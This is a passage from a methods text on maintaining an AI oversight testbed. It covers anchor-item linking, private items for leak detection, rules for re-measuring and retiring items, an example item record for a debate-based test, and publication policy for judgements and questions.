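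Five anchors are too few in practice. If each difficulty estimate has a typical error of 0.3, the adjustment has an error of about 0.19 with five anchors and about 0.09 with 20. The anchors should also cover the same subjects and range of difficulty as the whole testbed.

Judges that have answered both versions can also link them. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calibrated parts of a benchmark separately and linked them through models that had answered every part. Having people answer every part is rarely practical. Models with downloadable weights are especially useful as linking judges because they don't change. If one anchor is still hard for a 2025 model but suddenly easy for new models, and the other anchors haven't become easier, the new models may have trained on that anchor.

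The anchor items may also all be too easy for new judges. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which measures model safety, warns that its anchor set may contain too few items near a future model's level. Its solution is to generate new items at that level and link them to the old scale. Builders of an oversight testbed could do the same, but experts would first have to confirm the answers to the new items.

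### When to measure again and when to retire an item

The researcher should keep a share of the items private from the start. If judges improve more on the public items than on the private ones, the public items have probably leaked. With 100 items of each kind and accuracy near 50%, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, so this comparison can detect only a large leak. Private items sent to a commercial model are not completely private, since the company receives the text.

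Reasonable rules for the other items depend on what has changed.

| Change | What to measure again | What to do with the item |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or group of people will judge | Unaided and informed accuracy on the anchors, then on every item if the anchors disagree | Record separate figures for each group |
| A new model will assist | Its own accuracy, and how often it concedes when defending the distractor | Keep the item if the model knows the answer and can argue both sides |
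| Unaided judges usually get the item right | Unaided accuracy, with a second group | Move the item to the easy set |
| A model judge recognises the item | Accuracy on public and private items | Retire the item for that judge |
| Someone edits the wording | Everything | Give the item a new version number |
| An expert shows that the key is wrong | Past results, without the item | Withdraw the item and publish the correction |

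The second group matters because chance can make a sound item look too easy. If the threshold is 17 right out of 20, an item with a true accuracy of 70% has an 11% chance of reaching it in one group but only about a 1% chance of reaching it in both.

### A record for each item

These rules work only if someone has recorded each item's results, along with who was tested and when. A record for the Orley item might look like this:

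| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and version | Orley, version 2; version 1 had a longer key |
| Claim it supports | Debate helps lay judges who have not read the story |
| Key and evidence | The call is a lure; Orley notices that the cough repeats every forty seconds |
| Key check | Three readers chose the key before seeing the recorded answer |
| Distractor | The fever; 40 of 100 unaided judges chose it in the four-option pilot |
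| Unaided lay judges | 52 of 100 right |
| Lay judges with the full story | 28 of 30 right |
| Lay judges after debate | 128 of 200 right, across ten debates |
| Discrimination after debate | Upper half minus lower half 0.28, standard error 0.06 |
| DIF | Harder for nurses of equal ability (−2.0); kept, with separate figures |
| Leak check | 5 of 10 models chose the key from the options alone, in both orders |
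| Exposure | Private until release; sent to two commercial models |
| Next review | When the judges or debaters change |

The researcher should publish the individual judgements as well as the record that summarises them. The row for each judgement should give the item and its version, an anonymous code for the judge, the type of judge or exact model and prompt, the protocol, the debate, the order of the options, the choice, any confidence ratings and the date. Anyone could then recalculate the item's difficulty and discrimination, or run a DIF analysis on groups that the original researcher had not considered.

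Publishing the questions themselves is riskier because future models may train on them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* comes from an institute that is developing a commercial test and withholds the transcripts because they contain live test items. The paper reports only combined results, so outsiders can't check individual items.

The text of the Cambridge reading questions was public before many of Chen and colleagues' models were trained, so some of the models may have seen the answers. Chen and colleagues also couldn't recalculate the human statistics or find out which questions had appeared together in a test, because the public dataset doesn't include individual students' responses.

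A testbed can avoid most of both problems by publishing every judgement immediately but only some of the questions. The researcher would list the private questions by code number and release their text once the testbed stops using them. Until then, outsiders could find a question with negative discrimination but couldn't read it to check whether the answer key was wrong. A few independent experts should therefore have access to the private questions, under an agreement not to put them into any AI system that might train on them.
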